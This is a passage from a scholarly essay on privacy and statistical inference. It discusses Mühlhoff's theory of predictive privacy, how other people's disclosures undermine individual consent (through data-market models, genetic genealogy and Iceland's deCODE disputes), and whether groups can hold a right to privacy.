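It is hard to distinguish the retailer from the doctor by looking only at how each reached a conclusion, since both used facts that people had given them. Rumbold and Wilson distinguish them by asking what each person would want others to find out. In 1975, James Rachels offered a different test, based on relationships. A doctor's relationship with a patient makes the patient's health her business, and a shop has no such relationship with Alice. Rachels's test also gives a sensible answer when the patient would rather not hear the warning, which a test based on the patient's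 wishes does not.

Combining these ideas gives the most plausible verdicts. On the combined view, someone infringes a person's right to privacy by deliberately investigating a fact that she would want to keep from them, unless their relationship with her makes it their business. The guesser and the doctor therefore don't infringe the right, but the retailer does, even if Alice turns out to be healthy. So do Holmes and anyone who tries to work out from a sister's behaviour at dinner whether she has lost her job. Rumbold and Wilson accept these last two verdicts because they think other considerations can easily outweigh the right. Anyone who finds it absurd that a curious dinner guest infringes a right has good reason to side with Mainz, and would then have to base Alice's complaint on how the retailer got its data or what it does with the estimate.

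## What is predictive privacy, and why does it reject accuracy as a defence?

Philosophers writing about inferences usually ask what one observer knows, believes or tries to find out about one person. Mühlhoff is more concerned with companies that use some people's data to sort everybody else. In his theory, it hardly matters whether anyone at the retailer forms a belief about Alice or whether 46% is a good estimate.

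### Two definitions

Under Mühlhoff's first definition, published in 2021, someone violates a person's or group's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about them, against their will or without their knowledge, if the predictions lead to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. In a 2023 article, he weakened the last condition to require only that the prediction "could result in unequal treatment". The retailer violates Alice's predictive privacy under the 2021 wording once it raises her prices because of her score, but under the 2023 wording it already does so when it scores her for a system that could raise them.

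Mühlhoff's definition of "sensitive" information covers medical and political facts, as well as figures that make sense only inside a business, such as a customer's expected cost, if they affect what the customer can get. Otherwise a company could evade this definition by renaming a "likelihood to develop cancer" as an "insurance risk coefficient". He also holds the predictive system as a whole responsible, so it is no excuse that software set Alice's price and no employee saw her score.

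The 2023 article adds a second definition, which treats predictive privacy as a good that the law should protect for everyone. In this sense, it is the community's level of protection against the "predictive capacities of large data processors", which Mühlhoff calls prediction power. A company gains this power by training a model, before it applies the model to anyone, so he wants rules that take effect at that stage. He suggests, among other things, that a supervisory body should approve models in advance. He argues that individual lawsuits hold little promise, even where the damage to society is large, because people can rarely detect or prove that a company has made a prediction about them.

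His 2025 book on AI and power, *The Ethics of AI*, has a chapter on predictive privacy. Since 2025 the German Research Foundation has funded *Predictive Knowledge is Power*, a project on collective privacy that he runs with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier.

### Intrusion, re-identification and prediction

Mühlhoff compares prediction with two older threats to show that it is a new one. The last row of the table applies his comparison to the volunteers' study.

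| | Intrusion | Re-identification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant since | 1960 | 1990 | 2010 |
| Means | Hacking, leaks, broken encryption | Statistical attacks, background knowledge | Pattern matching in large datasets |
| Target | Confidential data | Anonymity in published datasets | Fairness, equal treatment |
| Protection | Data security | Differential privacy, federated learning | Predictive privacy |
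| In the example | A thief copies the volunteers' records | Someone traces a nameless record to a volunteer | The retailer looks up Alice's basket |

His example of re-identification dates from the late 1990s, when Massachusetts released hospital records covering about 135,000 state employees and their dependants, without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney still identified the record of the governor, William Weld. She could do so only because his record was in the file. A company can apply a predictive model to millions of people at almost no extra cost, including people who refused to give the company the information it wants.

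The "Target" row mixes goals with a side effect. Thieves want data and re-identifiers want names, but the retailer wants to sell things, and unequal treatment is a result. This suggests that Mühlhoff's main concern is how companies treat people, and that what companies find out matters to him mostly because it affects that treatment.

### The prediction gap

Mühlhoff divides the work of a predictive system into six steps. The operator collects records, trains a model and distributes it. Then the operator, or whoever else has the model, collects facts about a new person, calculates probabilities for her and acts on them. The prediction gap lies between calculating the probabilities and acting on them.

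Mühlhoff thinks a figure like Alice's 46% is information about the volunteers more than about her. To treat her as a patient, the retailer has to ignore the 54% chance that she is healthy. Mühlhoff calls this a bet, and says classical statistics doesn't support it because statistical inference is about populations. The bet causes errors, but he also thinks it offends human dignity, because it treats a person as if she already had the predicted trait and leaves her no room to differ from people with similar data. He suggests that companies show people the probabilities as well as the decision, and that systems be able to return "not predictable" and stop. He doesn't expect technical measures to solve the problem.

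Many companies never need to make that bet. Suppose the condition costs an insurer $1,000 a year for each customer who has it. If the insurer knows nothing about its customers' shopping, it needs $50 from each of them to cover this cost. If it uses the volunteers' table, it needs $457 from each customer with the pattern and $11 from each customer without it. The 875 customers who have the pattern, as Alice does, then pay a total of $400,000, which covers the cost of the 400 among them who are ill. Alice pays about nine times as much as she would without the table, although the insurer never concludes that she is ill.

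Mühlhoff blurs this distinction. In his example, someone crosses the gap by betting that a woman named Alice "will be more likely to develop cancer" because she smokes. But "more likely" is still a probability. If applying population figures to one person always crosses the gap, the insurer crosses it, and so does every doctor who reads a test result.

Liu and Liang (2020) argue that evidence that seems to be about an individual can be just as statistical as a bare statistic. If you hear someone call another person "sweetie", you conclude they are a couple because usually only couples talk like that. Medical tests work the same way. If a blood test were positive for 80% of people with Alice's condition and 5% of people without it, a positive result would put her chance at 46%, exactly as her basket does, and her doctor would know this only from data on other patients. Mühlhoff can reply that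 Alice agreed to the test, and that his definition covers only predictions made without someone's knowledge or against their will. That is a good reply, but it makes the missing agreement the problem and gives no reason to object to the comparison with other people.

### Why a correct prediction is no better

Suppose an employer turns down an applicant because a model predicts that she is prone to depression. In Mühlhoff's view, this violates her privacy whether or not the prediction is right. He also thinks that treating people differently based on predictions is "no more legitimate" just because the predictions are accurate enough.

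His 2021 paper gives part of the reason by separating two kinds of unfair bias. A system has misprediction bias if it is systematically wrong about some group. It makes what he calls biased predictions if it is right about people but its owner uses the results unjustly, for instance in a way that deepens existing inequality. Engineers can reduce misprediction bias, but dealing with biased predictions needs a political decision.

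On the volunteers' figures, an employer that rejected everyone with the pattern from a pool of 10,000 similar applicants would reject 875 people, 475 of them healthy. With a perfect model, it would reject 500 people, all of them ill. The 475 healthy applicants would no longer be rejected, but another 100 ill ones would be. Anyone who thinks the condition is no reason to reject people would find using the perfect model unjust too.

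Operators also judge accuracy by their own goals. According to Mühlhoff, a lender doesn't count it as an error when its model learns how high an interest rate a vulnerable customer will accept. An employer can see which of its hires turn out badly, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. If a court keeps a defendant in prison because a model predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can find out whether he would have. Correcting such errors often means tracking people after the decision, which creates another privacy problem.

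An accuracy requirement would still have some force against marketing predictions. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that these are nearly always wrong about individual consumers but can still increase profits. However, the retailer could comply with a law against inaccurate predictions by claiming only that Alice has a 46% chance of having the condition. That claim is accurate as a probability, and the retailer could go on treating her exactly as before.

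So Mühlhoff is right that accuracy doesn't justify a prediction, but accuracy still matters. The 475 healthy applicants have an extra complaint because they lost a job over a condition they don't have. Mühlhoff seems to assume this himself when he demands that operators find and correct mispredictions. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) gives another reason to keep asking whether predictions work. It criticises the belief that AI can infer everything from everything, which leads people to treat AI's inferences as conclusive and to give up on privacy. A person can reject accuracy as an excuse for the retailer and still ask for evidence that its model works.

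### How the theory differs from its rivals

Michele Loi and Markus Christen proposed "inferential privacy" in 2020. A person has more inferential privacy when others can make fewer logically valid inferences about her sensitive features from the available data. (Ghosh and Kleinberg use the term differently.) Mühlhoff objects that this definition ignores invalid inferences. Nobody can validly conclude from the table that Alice is ill, so a retailer that concludes it anyway does not reduce her inferential privacy. For Mühlhoff, that invalid inference is the main ethical problem.

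Mireille Hildebrandt called in 2009 for a shift from protecting data to protecting knowledge. Mühlhoff replies that knowledge is true and justified belief, while a false prediction can also violate predictive privacy. His criticism depends on a strict philosophical sense of "knowledge", but a writer on profiling may use the word for anything a profile's owner concludes from it. Hildebrandt's later theory seems closer to his. According to CLPR's *Privacy Theory 101*, it holds that privacy protects a part of the self that no computation can capture, and that people should be able to challenge machine-learning inferences about them. A healthy person whom a model has labelled ill could bring such a challenge.

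The "right to reasonable inferences" proposed by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt is weaker than predictive privacy, because Mühlhoff also objects to well-founded inferences. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) takes the term "predictive privacy harm", which is older than Mühlhoff's, from a 2014 paper by Crawford and Schultz. It uses the term for cases where statistical associations reveal something a person has not disclosed. A false prediction would not count, because it reveals nothing.

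### Is it only a rule against discrimination?

The clause about unequal treatment in the 2023 definition is ambiguous. If "unequal" means unfair, the definition seems to relabel discrimination as a privacy violation. If it only means different, the clause excludes almost nothing, because companies make predictions to treat people differently. Mühlhoff says that predictive systems are made to discriminate in this neutral sense.

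In 2021 Mühlhoff said that he included the condition about consequences for practical reasons, and he left open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation. His website, *The Predictive Privacy Project*, leaves the condition out. Without it, the wrong is predicting something sensitive about a person without her knowledge and against her will, which is close to Rumbold and Wilson's duty not to work out what someone wants to hide.

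*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case under Indian law in which a wrong of this kind occurs before any discrimination. A woman gives her name and address to get a loan, and the lender's AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. The argument is that the inference is unlawful because it serves a purpose nobody told her about, even if the lender never treats her differently. India's data protection board has not yet tested this argument. The argument also depends on what the woman was told about her own data, so it does not help someone who objects to the use of other people's data.

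Discrimination law also has gaps because, as Mittelstadt pointed out in 2017, the groups that algorithms put together often don't match the classes it protects. For example, no statute protects people who buy a particular mix of products.

The public may nonetheless care more about the consequences. In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), participants expected others to use their demographic or personality data to stereotype, discriminate against or manipulate them, but were much less inclined to see such data as private in itself. The clause about unequal treatment is therefore more convincing as a guide to which predictions the law should deal with first than as an explanation of why a prediction violates privacy.

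### Bankers and doctors have always guessed

Mühlhoff accepts that people were making such bets long before AI. Bank advisers judged creditworthiness by stereotypes, doctors chose treatments on personal assessments, and personnel staff guessed how applicants would perform. Replacing models with people would not end the betting and could produce more errors. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a century of evidence that statistical methods predict better than clinical judgment when there are few possible outcomes and the data are machine-readable. He adds that this way of evaluating predictions measures only average performance, which may not reassure someone the better method misjudges.

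Mühlhoff replies that automation changes the scale. A prejudiced banker affects the customers of one branch, and someone he turns away can try another bank. If every lender buys the same model, the same people could be turned away everywhere. This is a good reason to worry more about models than about bankers, but it concerns how much harm they do and who has power over whom, so it supports his second definition better than his first. The first would also condemn a single banker who secretly used other customers' records to judge one applicant.

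The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, writing about police use of crime statistics, argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" permits some statistical predictions. On her account, citizens must be able to anticipate which variables will count and choose to avoid them, and police must not use properties people did not choose as evidence that they broke the law. If the same standard applied to shops, Alice could complain that she could not have known which products would mark her as ill. A prediction from her mother's genetic test would be worse, because she could do nothing to avoid it.

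### Predictions that people would welcome

The theory may also cover predictions that help people. Alice's doctor does not violate her predictive privacy if she has agreed to the prediction. But the Icelandic women whom Decode could identify as BRCA2 carriers without testing them had not agreed, and some would have wanted a warning.

Both versions of the first definition cover predictions made without a person's knowledge *or* against her will, so they include a prediction that she didn't know about but would have welcomed. In the summary of the 2023 article and on the website, Mühlhoff writes "and", which excludes it. The "and" version fits these women better, but it is hard to apply, because asking a woman whether she wants to know about her risk hints that there is something to know. Mühlhoff mentions people who might never want to learn that they will develop an incurable genetic disease.

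His main reply is that predictive privacy is not an absolute right. It has to be weighed against safety, freedom and other values, and he thinks this weighing will often be political. So he uses "violation" to mean roughly what Rumbold and Wilson call an infringement, which good reasons can justify. In 2023 he proposed that the law list permitted uses of anonymised mass data, such as health research, spam filtering and content moderation, and forbid reuse for other purposes.

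This would allow a hospital to use a model like Delphi-2M and stop an insurer from using it to set premiums. But whoever writes the list would have to decide the hard cases. Facebook, for example, has said that it uses AI to identify suicidal users from their posts and alerts the authorities in acute cases. Some users would object to this, although it would save the lives of others. The definition doesn't determine whether such a system belongs on the list.

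### Is "privacy" the right name?

Under Mühlhoff's second definition, a "violation of predictive privacy" is a political, economic and technological situation in which predictive models increase inequality and make it easy to exploit people's weaknesses. A company can contribute to this situation without having predicted anything about Alice. Like Thomson's neighbour before he points his device at anyone's house, such a company has not yet violated anybody's right to privacy, according to most theories of that right.

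The best defence of the name draws on Priscilla Regan's argument that privacy is a collective value, because technology and markets make it hard for one person to have privacy unless everyone has a similar minimum. This fits Alice's position, because neither her own secrecy nor each volunteer's consent protects her. *You Still See Me* (2024) adds that for some uses of AI, a system's usefulness may itself be an intrusion, however well its makers protect the people whose data they used.

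But the second definition covers only large data processors. A landlord or a former partner can now paste Alice's posts into a language model and ask about her health, which is a much more familiar kind of privacy violation than a company's unused model. The first definition would cover this case if the answer could affect how they treat her. Mühlhoff also warns that a cooperative owned by its users could train models that others then use to discriminate against minorities. If so, breaking up the large companies would not be enough.

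The first definition, without its clause about consequences, describes a wrong to Alice that most people would recognise as a breach of privacy, while the second describes a danger to the public. Someone could agree that companies should not be free to build such models but deny that an unused model violates anyone's privacy. The case for restricting that model would then rest on the harm it makes possible.

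## Can one person consent to data that reveals facts about others?

Organisations usually justify using personal data by saying that the people who supplied it agreed. Suppose all 10,000 volunteers had agreed that the research team could sell its results to shops. None of them could then complain about the sale, but the retailer would still estimate Alice's chance of having the condition at 46% without asking her.

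### When refusing makes little difference

A company can ask everyone for a sensitive fact, use data from the few who agree to find a rule that predicts it, and apply that rule to everyone who refused. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. The more representative the people who agree are, the less refusing protects everyone else.

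In the volunteers' study, even thousands of refusals would have barely affected the retailer's prediction. The 46% comes from the 875 volunteers with the pattern, and a sample of that size typically misses the true rate by about 1.7 percentage points. If a random half of all the volunteers, 5,000 people, had refused, the typical error would have been about 2.4 points. The error also barely depends on how many shoppers there are, so the same number of volunteers would be enough for a town or a large country.

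Refusal works better if the people who refuse are the ones with the condition. If all 500 volunteers with the condition had stayed away, the team could have learned nothing about how such people shop. But the volunteers would have had to foresee what a shop might do with the study and give up the medical benefits.

Refusing can even expose the person who refuses. Besides dependencies based on ties and similarity, Barocas and Levy describe dependencies based on difference, in which other people's disclosures make someone stand out. Suppose 3 of a firm's 100 employees have an illness, and 95 healthy employees volunteer their test results. An employer who knows there are 3 cases can work out that they are among the 5 who refused, so each refuser's chance of having the illness goes from 3% to 60%, even though the 95 disclosed facts only about themselves. In her review for Jotwell, a site where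 legal scholars discuss recent work, Natalie Ram notes that trying to hide can make someone stand out more. The National Security Agency, for example, has treated the use of encryption as a reason to keep a message.

Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent. They point out that in medicine, an ethics board has usually judged a study acceptable before anyone asks a patient to consent, while online, consent is often the only check.

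### Why other people's disclosures lower the price of privacy

People who say they value privacy often give their data away for very little, and some economists infer that they don't value it much. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation and illustrate it with a two-person model.

A platform wants to estimate the same trait in Dana and Alice, such as how much each would pay for insurance. The trait has a correlation of 0.8 across pairs like them. The platform's uncertainty about each woman, measured as the average squared error of its best guess, starts at 1. If Dana discloses her trait, the platform's best guess for Alice becomes the average plus 0.8 times Dana's difference from the average. Its average squared error for Alice falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so Dana's disclosure removes 64% of the platform's uncertainty about Alice.

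Suppose full knowledge of either woman is worth $100 to the platform. Dana would need $50 to give up all her privacy and Alice would need $175, and each loses in proportion to what the platform learns about her. If their traits were unrelated, the platform would buy Dana's data for $50 and would not buy Alice's.

Because the traits are correlated, when Dana sells her data, Alice loses 64% of her privacy, a loss Alice values at $112. Selling Alice's own data would then reveal only the remaining 36%, so she will accept $63 for it. Alice's data in turn reveal 64% of what there is to know about Dana, so Dana's price falls from $50 to $18.

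| Who sells | Paid to Dana | Paid to Alice | Platform's gain | Dana's gain | Alice's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Dana | $50 | $0 | $114 | $0 | −$112 | $2 |
| Both | $18 | $63 | $119 | −$32 | −$112 | −$25 |

The platform does best by buying from both, although the total is then negative. Neither woman gains by refusing, since the other's data would expose her anyway. Someone who saw Alice sell for $63 might conclude that she cares little about privacy, although she would have refused $170 if Dana had not sold her data. If Alice valued her privacy at $300, the platform wouldn't buy from her, and she would lose $192 worth of privacy through Dana's data without being paid.

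These figures assume that the data reveal each trait exactly. The formal model adds random error to everyone's data. When the error varies as much as the trait does, Dana's disclosure removes only 32% of the uncertainty about Alice, and the price of Alice's data falls by 45% instead of 64%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a data market is efficient if other people's data reveals nothing about those who value their privacy more than the platform values their data. If those people resemble people who sell their data, the outcome can be worse than having no market, and competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix this. But the model shows only that oversharing can happen. The extent depends on how much money people would actually demand to give up their privacy, which market prices don't reveal.

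They propose a remedy in which a trusted mediator holds everyone's data and removes whatever the sellers' data reveal about people who don't want to sell. In the example, the mediator would subtract 0.8 times Alice's trait from Dana's and pass on only the result, which is uncorrelated with Alice's trait. The platform would then know 36% about Dana, although they say it would know as much about the sellers as before. That can't be true for two people this alike, because a platform that knew everything about Dana would also know a good deal about Alice. The total gain would still be $18, better than any row of the table. But the mediator would need Alice's data to protect her, and she may not trust it any more than she trusts the platform.

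### When other people's data help

If both women valued their privacy at less than $100, both sales would be worthwhile in total, although in this model the platform would keep the gains. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes a case in which consumers benefit. Suppose people's traits are unrelated but their measurements share the same error, as when a laboratory's faulty machine makes every reading too high. One patient's reading is misleading, but with thousands of readings the laboratory can work out the error and correct them all. A market may fail to bring these readings together. A buyer can get each person's data cheaply when other people's data can substitute for it. These readings can't substitute for one another, so no intermediary can make a profit by collecting them.

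Other people's data can also help some customers and hurt others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a seller who offers each customer either a high price or a low one. Suppose an insurer can quote $300 or $100 for a policy that costs it nothing to provide, and everyone will pay at least $100. Quoting $300 earns more on average only if the chance that the customer will pay it is above one third. If the insurer estimates Alice's chance at 30%, it quotes $100. If a record about somebody similar raises that estimate to 35%, it quotes $300, and Alice either pays three times as much or goes without the policy. If such a record lowers another customer's estimate from 35% to 30%, the insurer quotes that customer $100 instead of $300.

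Sun finds that in this model a ban on disclosure is never best, because it would also prevent the discounts. A better rule lets each customer veto the use of another person's record in setting her own price. This moves the right to consent from Dana to Alice, which suits the problem much better. But an insurer might take the veto as a sign that she would pay more, just as the employer drew conclusions about the five employees who withheld their test results. The right would need a rule against drawing conclusions from its use.

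### Viljoen's case for deciding together

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that giving individuals more control over their own data can't protect people from what other people's data reveals about them. Viljoen imagines Adam, a former gang member who posts a photo of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang mark, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses the photos to train software for the police, who detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company "vertical" and his relation to Ben "horizontal". Most proposals for privacy reform would give Adam more power over the company, which wouldn't help Ben because Adam is happy with how it used his photo. It also makes no difference to Ben whether the photo came from Adam or from someone else with the tattoo.

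Viljoen accepts that economists can describe the effect on Ben as an externality, a harm to someone outside the deal, but thinks the comparison with pollution is misleading. A factory would get rid of its smoke if it could do so for free, whereas a company wants Adam's data because of what they reveal about people like Ben. This is also a practical problem for the mediator, because removing what Dana's data reveal about Alice would take $64 worth of information out of the platform's purchase.

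Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which data to collect and for what purposes. Some Native American tribes already decide collectively whether researchers may use their members' samples. But a majority can agree to something that mainly endangers a minority. In another of Viljoen's examples, a homeowner installs a doorbell camera that shares alerts with the police. The camera films both her white neighbour and her Black neighbour, but the Black neighbour runs a greater risk of violence as a result. If the street voted on cameras, the other residents could easily outvote the Black neighbour. Viljoen answers that democracy requires treating people as equals, so a vote alone would not be enough. Somebody would then have to judge when a majority had gone too far.

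### Do the volunteers wrong Alice?

In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz argue that people almost never violate another person's right to privacy by sharing facts about themselves, even when those facts expose someone else, as the volunteers' data expose Alice. They reason that a duty is fair only if the people who have it can find out what it requires. Someone who talks about her own life can't know what a listener could infer about others, because that depends on what else the listener knows and how well he reasons. In one of their cases, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly but is careful not to mention his brother's health. The friend, who has been reading medical journals, works out what is wrong. Munch and Mainz think it would be unfair to call Miles a wrongdoer.

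They also argue from consistency. If people are responsible for everything others could infer about third parties from what they share, it seems fair that they should also lose any right to object to inferences about themselves. But then anyone who posted a holiday photo would lose the right to object to a dermatologist inferring any illness visible in it, which is also unfair.

Like the smoking argument, this argument excuses the volunteers but not the retailer, which knows exactly what it is inferring. Munch and Mainz accept that companies may have separate duties, and that someone who knowingly helps to train an invasive system may do wrong, though not by violating privacy. They also allow that members of the public may owe it to one another to introduce regulation.

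Their likely exception is genetics. Peter takes a DNA test, learns that he is predisposed to heart disease, and posts the result online. His identical twin, Carl, already knew that he had the same predisposition and had kept it secret. Peter could hardly claim he didn't know the post would expose Carl, since it is well known that identical twins share their genes.

### Iceland's two disputes

Icelandic authorities have faced this question twice. A 1998 law allowed a private company to build a national database of the medical records of everyone who didn't opt out. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the health authorities to keep her dead father's records out of it, and they refused. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she could not opt out on her father's behalf, but that she had an interest of her own, because people might use his records to infer hereditary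 traits that she shared. The court also found the law's privacy safeguards inadequate, and the company, deCODE Genetics, never built the database.

The ruling gave a relative a say over records that weren't hers. It did not settle what should happen if a living father wants to share his records and his daughter objects, as in the dispute between Peter and Carl.

Ten years later deCODE asked to estimate the genotypes of about 280,000 Icelanders who had never agreed to take part, and to link the estimates to hospital records. It would make the estimates from its DNA samples and from family trees covering nearly everyone in the country. Suppose Alice has never given a sample. If her son carries a rare variant, there is about a one-half chance that he got it from her. If her sister's son carries it too, both boys almost certainly inherited it from their mothers, which would make Alice a carrier.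 Both boys may have consented, but neither boy's sample alone would have shown that Alice carries the variant.

In 2013 Iceland's Data Protection Authority turned the request down and said that deCODE needed informed consent from the people whose genotypes it wanted to estimate. This gave the people being predicted the right to refuse, as Sun's rule would. But deCODE could still make the estimates, and it later claimed that it could identify untested BRCA2 carriers. In 2018 it opened a website where Icelanders could ask whether they carried the Icelandic BRCA2 mutation, which let people who wanted a warning get one without imposing it on others.

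### Finding people through their cousins

A distant relative's DNA can reveal who someone is. In April 2018, California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, after uploading DNA from a crime scene to a genealogy website and finding his distant relatives. Later that year, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used the profiles of 1.28 million customers of a testing company to estimate, in *Science*, that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or a closer relative. They calculated that a database covering 2% of a population would give nearly everyone in that population such a match.

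A database that covers only a small share of the population can still be likely to include at least one of a person's distant relatives. If Alice has 200 third cousins and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them is there is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. If each cousin's chance is only 0.5%, she still has a 63% chance of at least one match.

Erlich and colleagues estimated that a match alone leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles removes 57% of them, knowing their age to within five years removes 91% of the rest, and knowing their sex halves what remains, leaving 16 or 17 people.

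Genealogy websites have mostly dealt with this by asking their users for consent. In 2019 GEDmatch, the site used in the DeAngelo case, began to exclude users from police searches unless they opted in. Within months, a Florida detective had obtained a warrant to search the whole database. Even if police always respected the opt-in, it would cover only the person who uploaded the profile, and one cousin's profile can be enough to identify a relative who never agreed.

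The testing company 23andMe shows how little individuals can do about this once a database is large. In 2023 hackers broke into about 14,000 of its accounts and used a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives to obtain information about 6.9 million people, who had at least joined the service. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' data without their express consent. By June about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers had asked it to delete their data. In July a nonprofit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million. The remaining 13 million customers equal nearly 4% of the American population, though some live abroad. That is almost twice the share that Erlich and colleagues thought sufficient. Neither the lawsuit nor the deletions gave any say to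 relatives who had never taken a test.

### A law that protects the relative

American law has handled one part of the problem without relying on consent. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and bars employers with 15 or more workers from using it in hiring, firing and promotion. Under the act, a person's genetic information includes the genetic tests and illnesses of relatives as distant as her first cousins' children. If Alice's mother tests positive for a BRCA2 mutation and makes the result public, Alice's health insurer still can't charge Alice more because of it.

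Alice has this protection whether or not she knows about the test, and her mother is still free to talk about it. The Act also generally forbids employers from asking for such information, which is why Ram's review credits it with protecting employees' privacy as well as preventing discrimination.

The law does not, however, cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it does not stop the police from searching DNA databases for a suspect's cousins. It protects Alice only against predictions from genes and family illness. An insurer would break the law if it raised her estimated risk from 5% to 46% because of her mother's genetic test, but not if it did so because of her shopping.

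## Can a group have a right to privacy?

The American law on genetic information gives Alice her own claim against her insurer, but it doesn't recognize her family as a group that could have one. Some philosophers and lawyers think the law should also give groups, perhaps including the shoppers who share Alice's pattern, a right to privacy. Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy mentions groups as well as persons, but it doesn't explain how a group could hold such a right.

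### From the huddle to the profile

The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein wrote "Group Privacy: The Right to Huddle" in 1977. Football players in a huddle have to trust one another not to reveal their plan to the other side, and a married couple or a client and lawyer need similar trust when they confide in each other. Bloustein called group privacy "an extension of individual privacy". In his view, the right belonged to the people in the group and protected what they told one another. Alan Westin, the author of *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), thought that organisations also need some secrecy of their own to run their affairs.

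American courts have protected the privacy of some groups. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, and the civil rights organisation refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP in 1958. It let the organisation assert its members' rights because a member who went to court to keep her membership secret would have had to reveal it.

Bloustein and Westin wrote about people who know they belong together and have something to hide from outsiders, whereas the shoppers with Alice's pattern have told each other nothing. In 1999 the Dutch philosopher Anton Vedder described a problem much closer to that of the shoppers. When an analyst removes the names from a set of records and works out a generalisation about a group, the usual privacy rules stop applying, although the generalisation can harm members in the same sort of way as a fact recorded under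 their names. Vedder proposed "categorical privacy" to protect against this.

Vedder worried most about what he called non-distributive profiles, which are true of a group as a whole but not of each member. The retailer's 46% is one of these, since each person with the pattern either has the condition or doesn't. He still thought that the interests at stake belonged to individuals. He doubted that such loose groups could hold a collective right, because they have no organisation through which to exercise it.

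*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) reopened the question of whether a group can have a right to privacy. The book collects essays by lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. Its editors ask whether a theory can move from "their" privacy, meaning that of the group's members, to "its" privacy, meaning that of the group itself.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that a group has a right to privacy may be making any of three claims.

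| Claim | Who holds the right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Members can exercise their own rights together | Each member | Buyers of a faulty tumble dryer join one lawsuit |
| Members share an interest that the law should protect | Perhaps nobody | Everyone in a postcode would like lenders to ignore it |
| The group has a right of its own | The group | A nation has a right to govern itself |

The claims have different consequences when members disagree. Suppose a lender wants to use the health records of Alice's neighbourhood. If each resident has her own right, Alice can give up only hers. If the neighbourhood holds the right, it could agree or refuse on behalf of a resident who wanted the opposite. If the residents merely share an interest, a legislature can protect it, as it protects clean air, without deciding that anyone holds a right.

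Floridi explains the difference with a pile of books. The pile is flammable because each book is, but it may be too heavy for one person to lift even if each book is light. A California law that lets minors delete their old posts is like the flammable pile, since it protects minors as a group only by protecting each one. He thinks a private funeral is more like the heavy pile. No single mourner has a right to a private funeral, and it seems odd to treat the family's privacy as the sum of the mourners' separate privacies.

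### Groups that an analyst makes

An ad hoc group, unlike a family, exists only because an analyst sorted people in a certain way. Floridi's chapter argues that such a group can still have a claim to privacy, because every grouping depends on somebody's purpose. A retailer that wants to sell baby products, for example, looks for the pregnant women of Oxford, and its choice of criterion determines who is in the group. Floridi argues that by profiling these women as a group, the retailer also makes it possible for them to claim privacy as a group. They need not know about the profiling, just as a person whose letters someone has secretly opened has a complaint before she finds out.

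He also compares most people to sardines. A sardine may think the fishermen are after it in particular, but they want the shoal, so saving the sardine means protecting the shoal. In his view, people who use big data are similarly indifferent to individuals. A hostile user of a dataset may not care who Alice is, only whether she goes to a particular mosque or has visited an abortion clinic.

The argument about purposes shows that an ad hoc group can have clear boundaries, but not that it has rights. One of Floridi's examples is a class action over Electrolux dryers that could catch fire. The terms of the settlement determined who was in the class, but the lawsuit combined claims that each buyer already had because she had bought a dangerous dryer. The sardine comparison likewise gives a good reason for rules that cover whole groups, for the sake of the people in them. Floridi accepts that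 this weaker kind of protection is the least the law should offer, and hopes it will be a first step.

He wants more because he thinks a person's information is part of who she is, so that breaching her privacy is closer to kidnapping than to trespassing. He says the same of groups. This is plausible for a family or a people with a shared history, but much less so for the buyers of a particular mix of products, who had no group identity for the retailer to damage.

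### Danger without names

Linnet Taylor argues from cases in which people could be harmed even if nobody learns who they are. In 2013 the phone company Orange gave researchers the calling records of five million subscribers in Côte d'Ivoire, after removing the names and blurring the details. Two computer scientists showed that an observer could still use the records of one anonymous subscriber who made many calls to find the places where that person's social circle gathered. Many of the countries where this research takes place had no data protection law at the time, and a group may have most reason to fear its own government.

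Taylor asks what a government could do with the phones on a boat of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. The phones could show how many people were on board, which country's networks the phones came from and which route the passengers had taken. Without needing any names, an official could guess from this whether the passengers were Syrians likely to claim asylum or West Africans looking for work, and decide whether to send help.

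Another of her examples is the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when Liberia fenced off a slum and kept the healthy inside with the sick. Most phones there could be located only to the nearest antenna. Taylor feared that such data would encourage quarantines like this one by making officials more afraid of a district without showing them who in it was ill. A later assessment, which she cites, found that only records of identifiable individuals could have helped against Ebola, and that tracking groups by phone would not have. Hiding people's identities would therefore have removed the data's medical benefit but left the risk of such quarantines.

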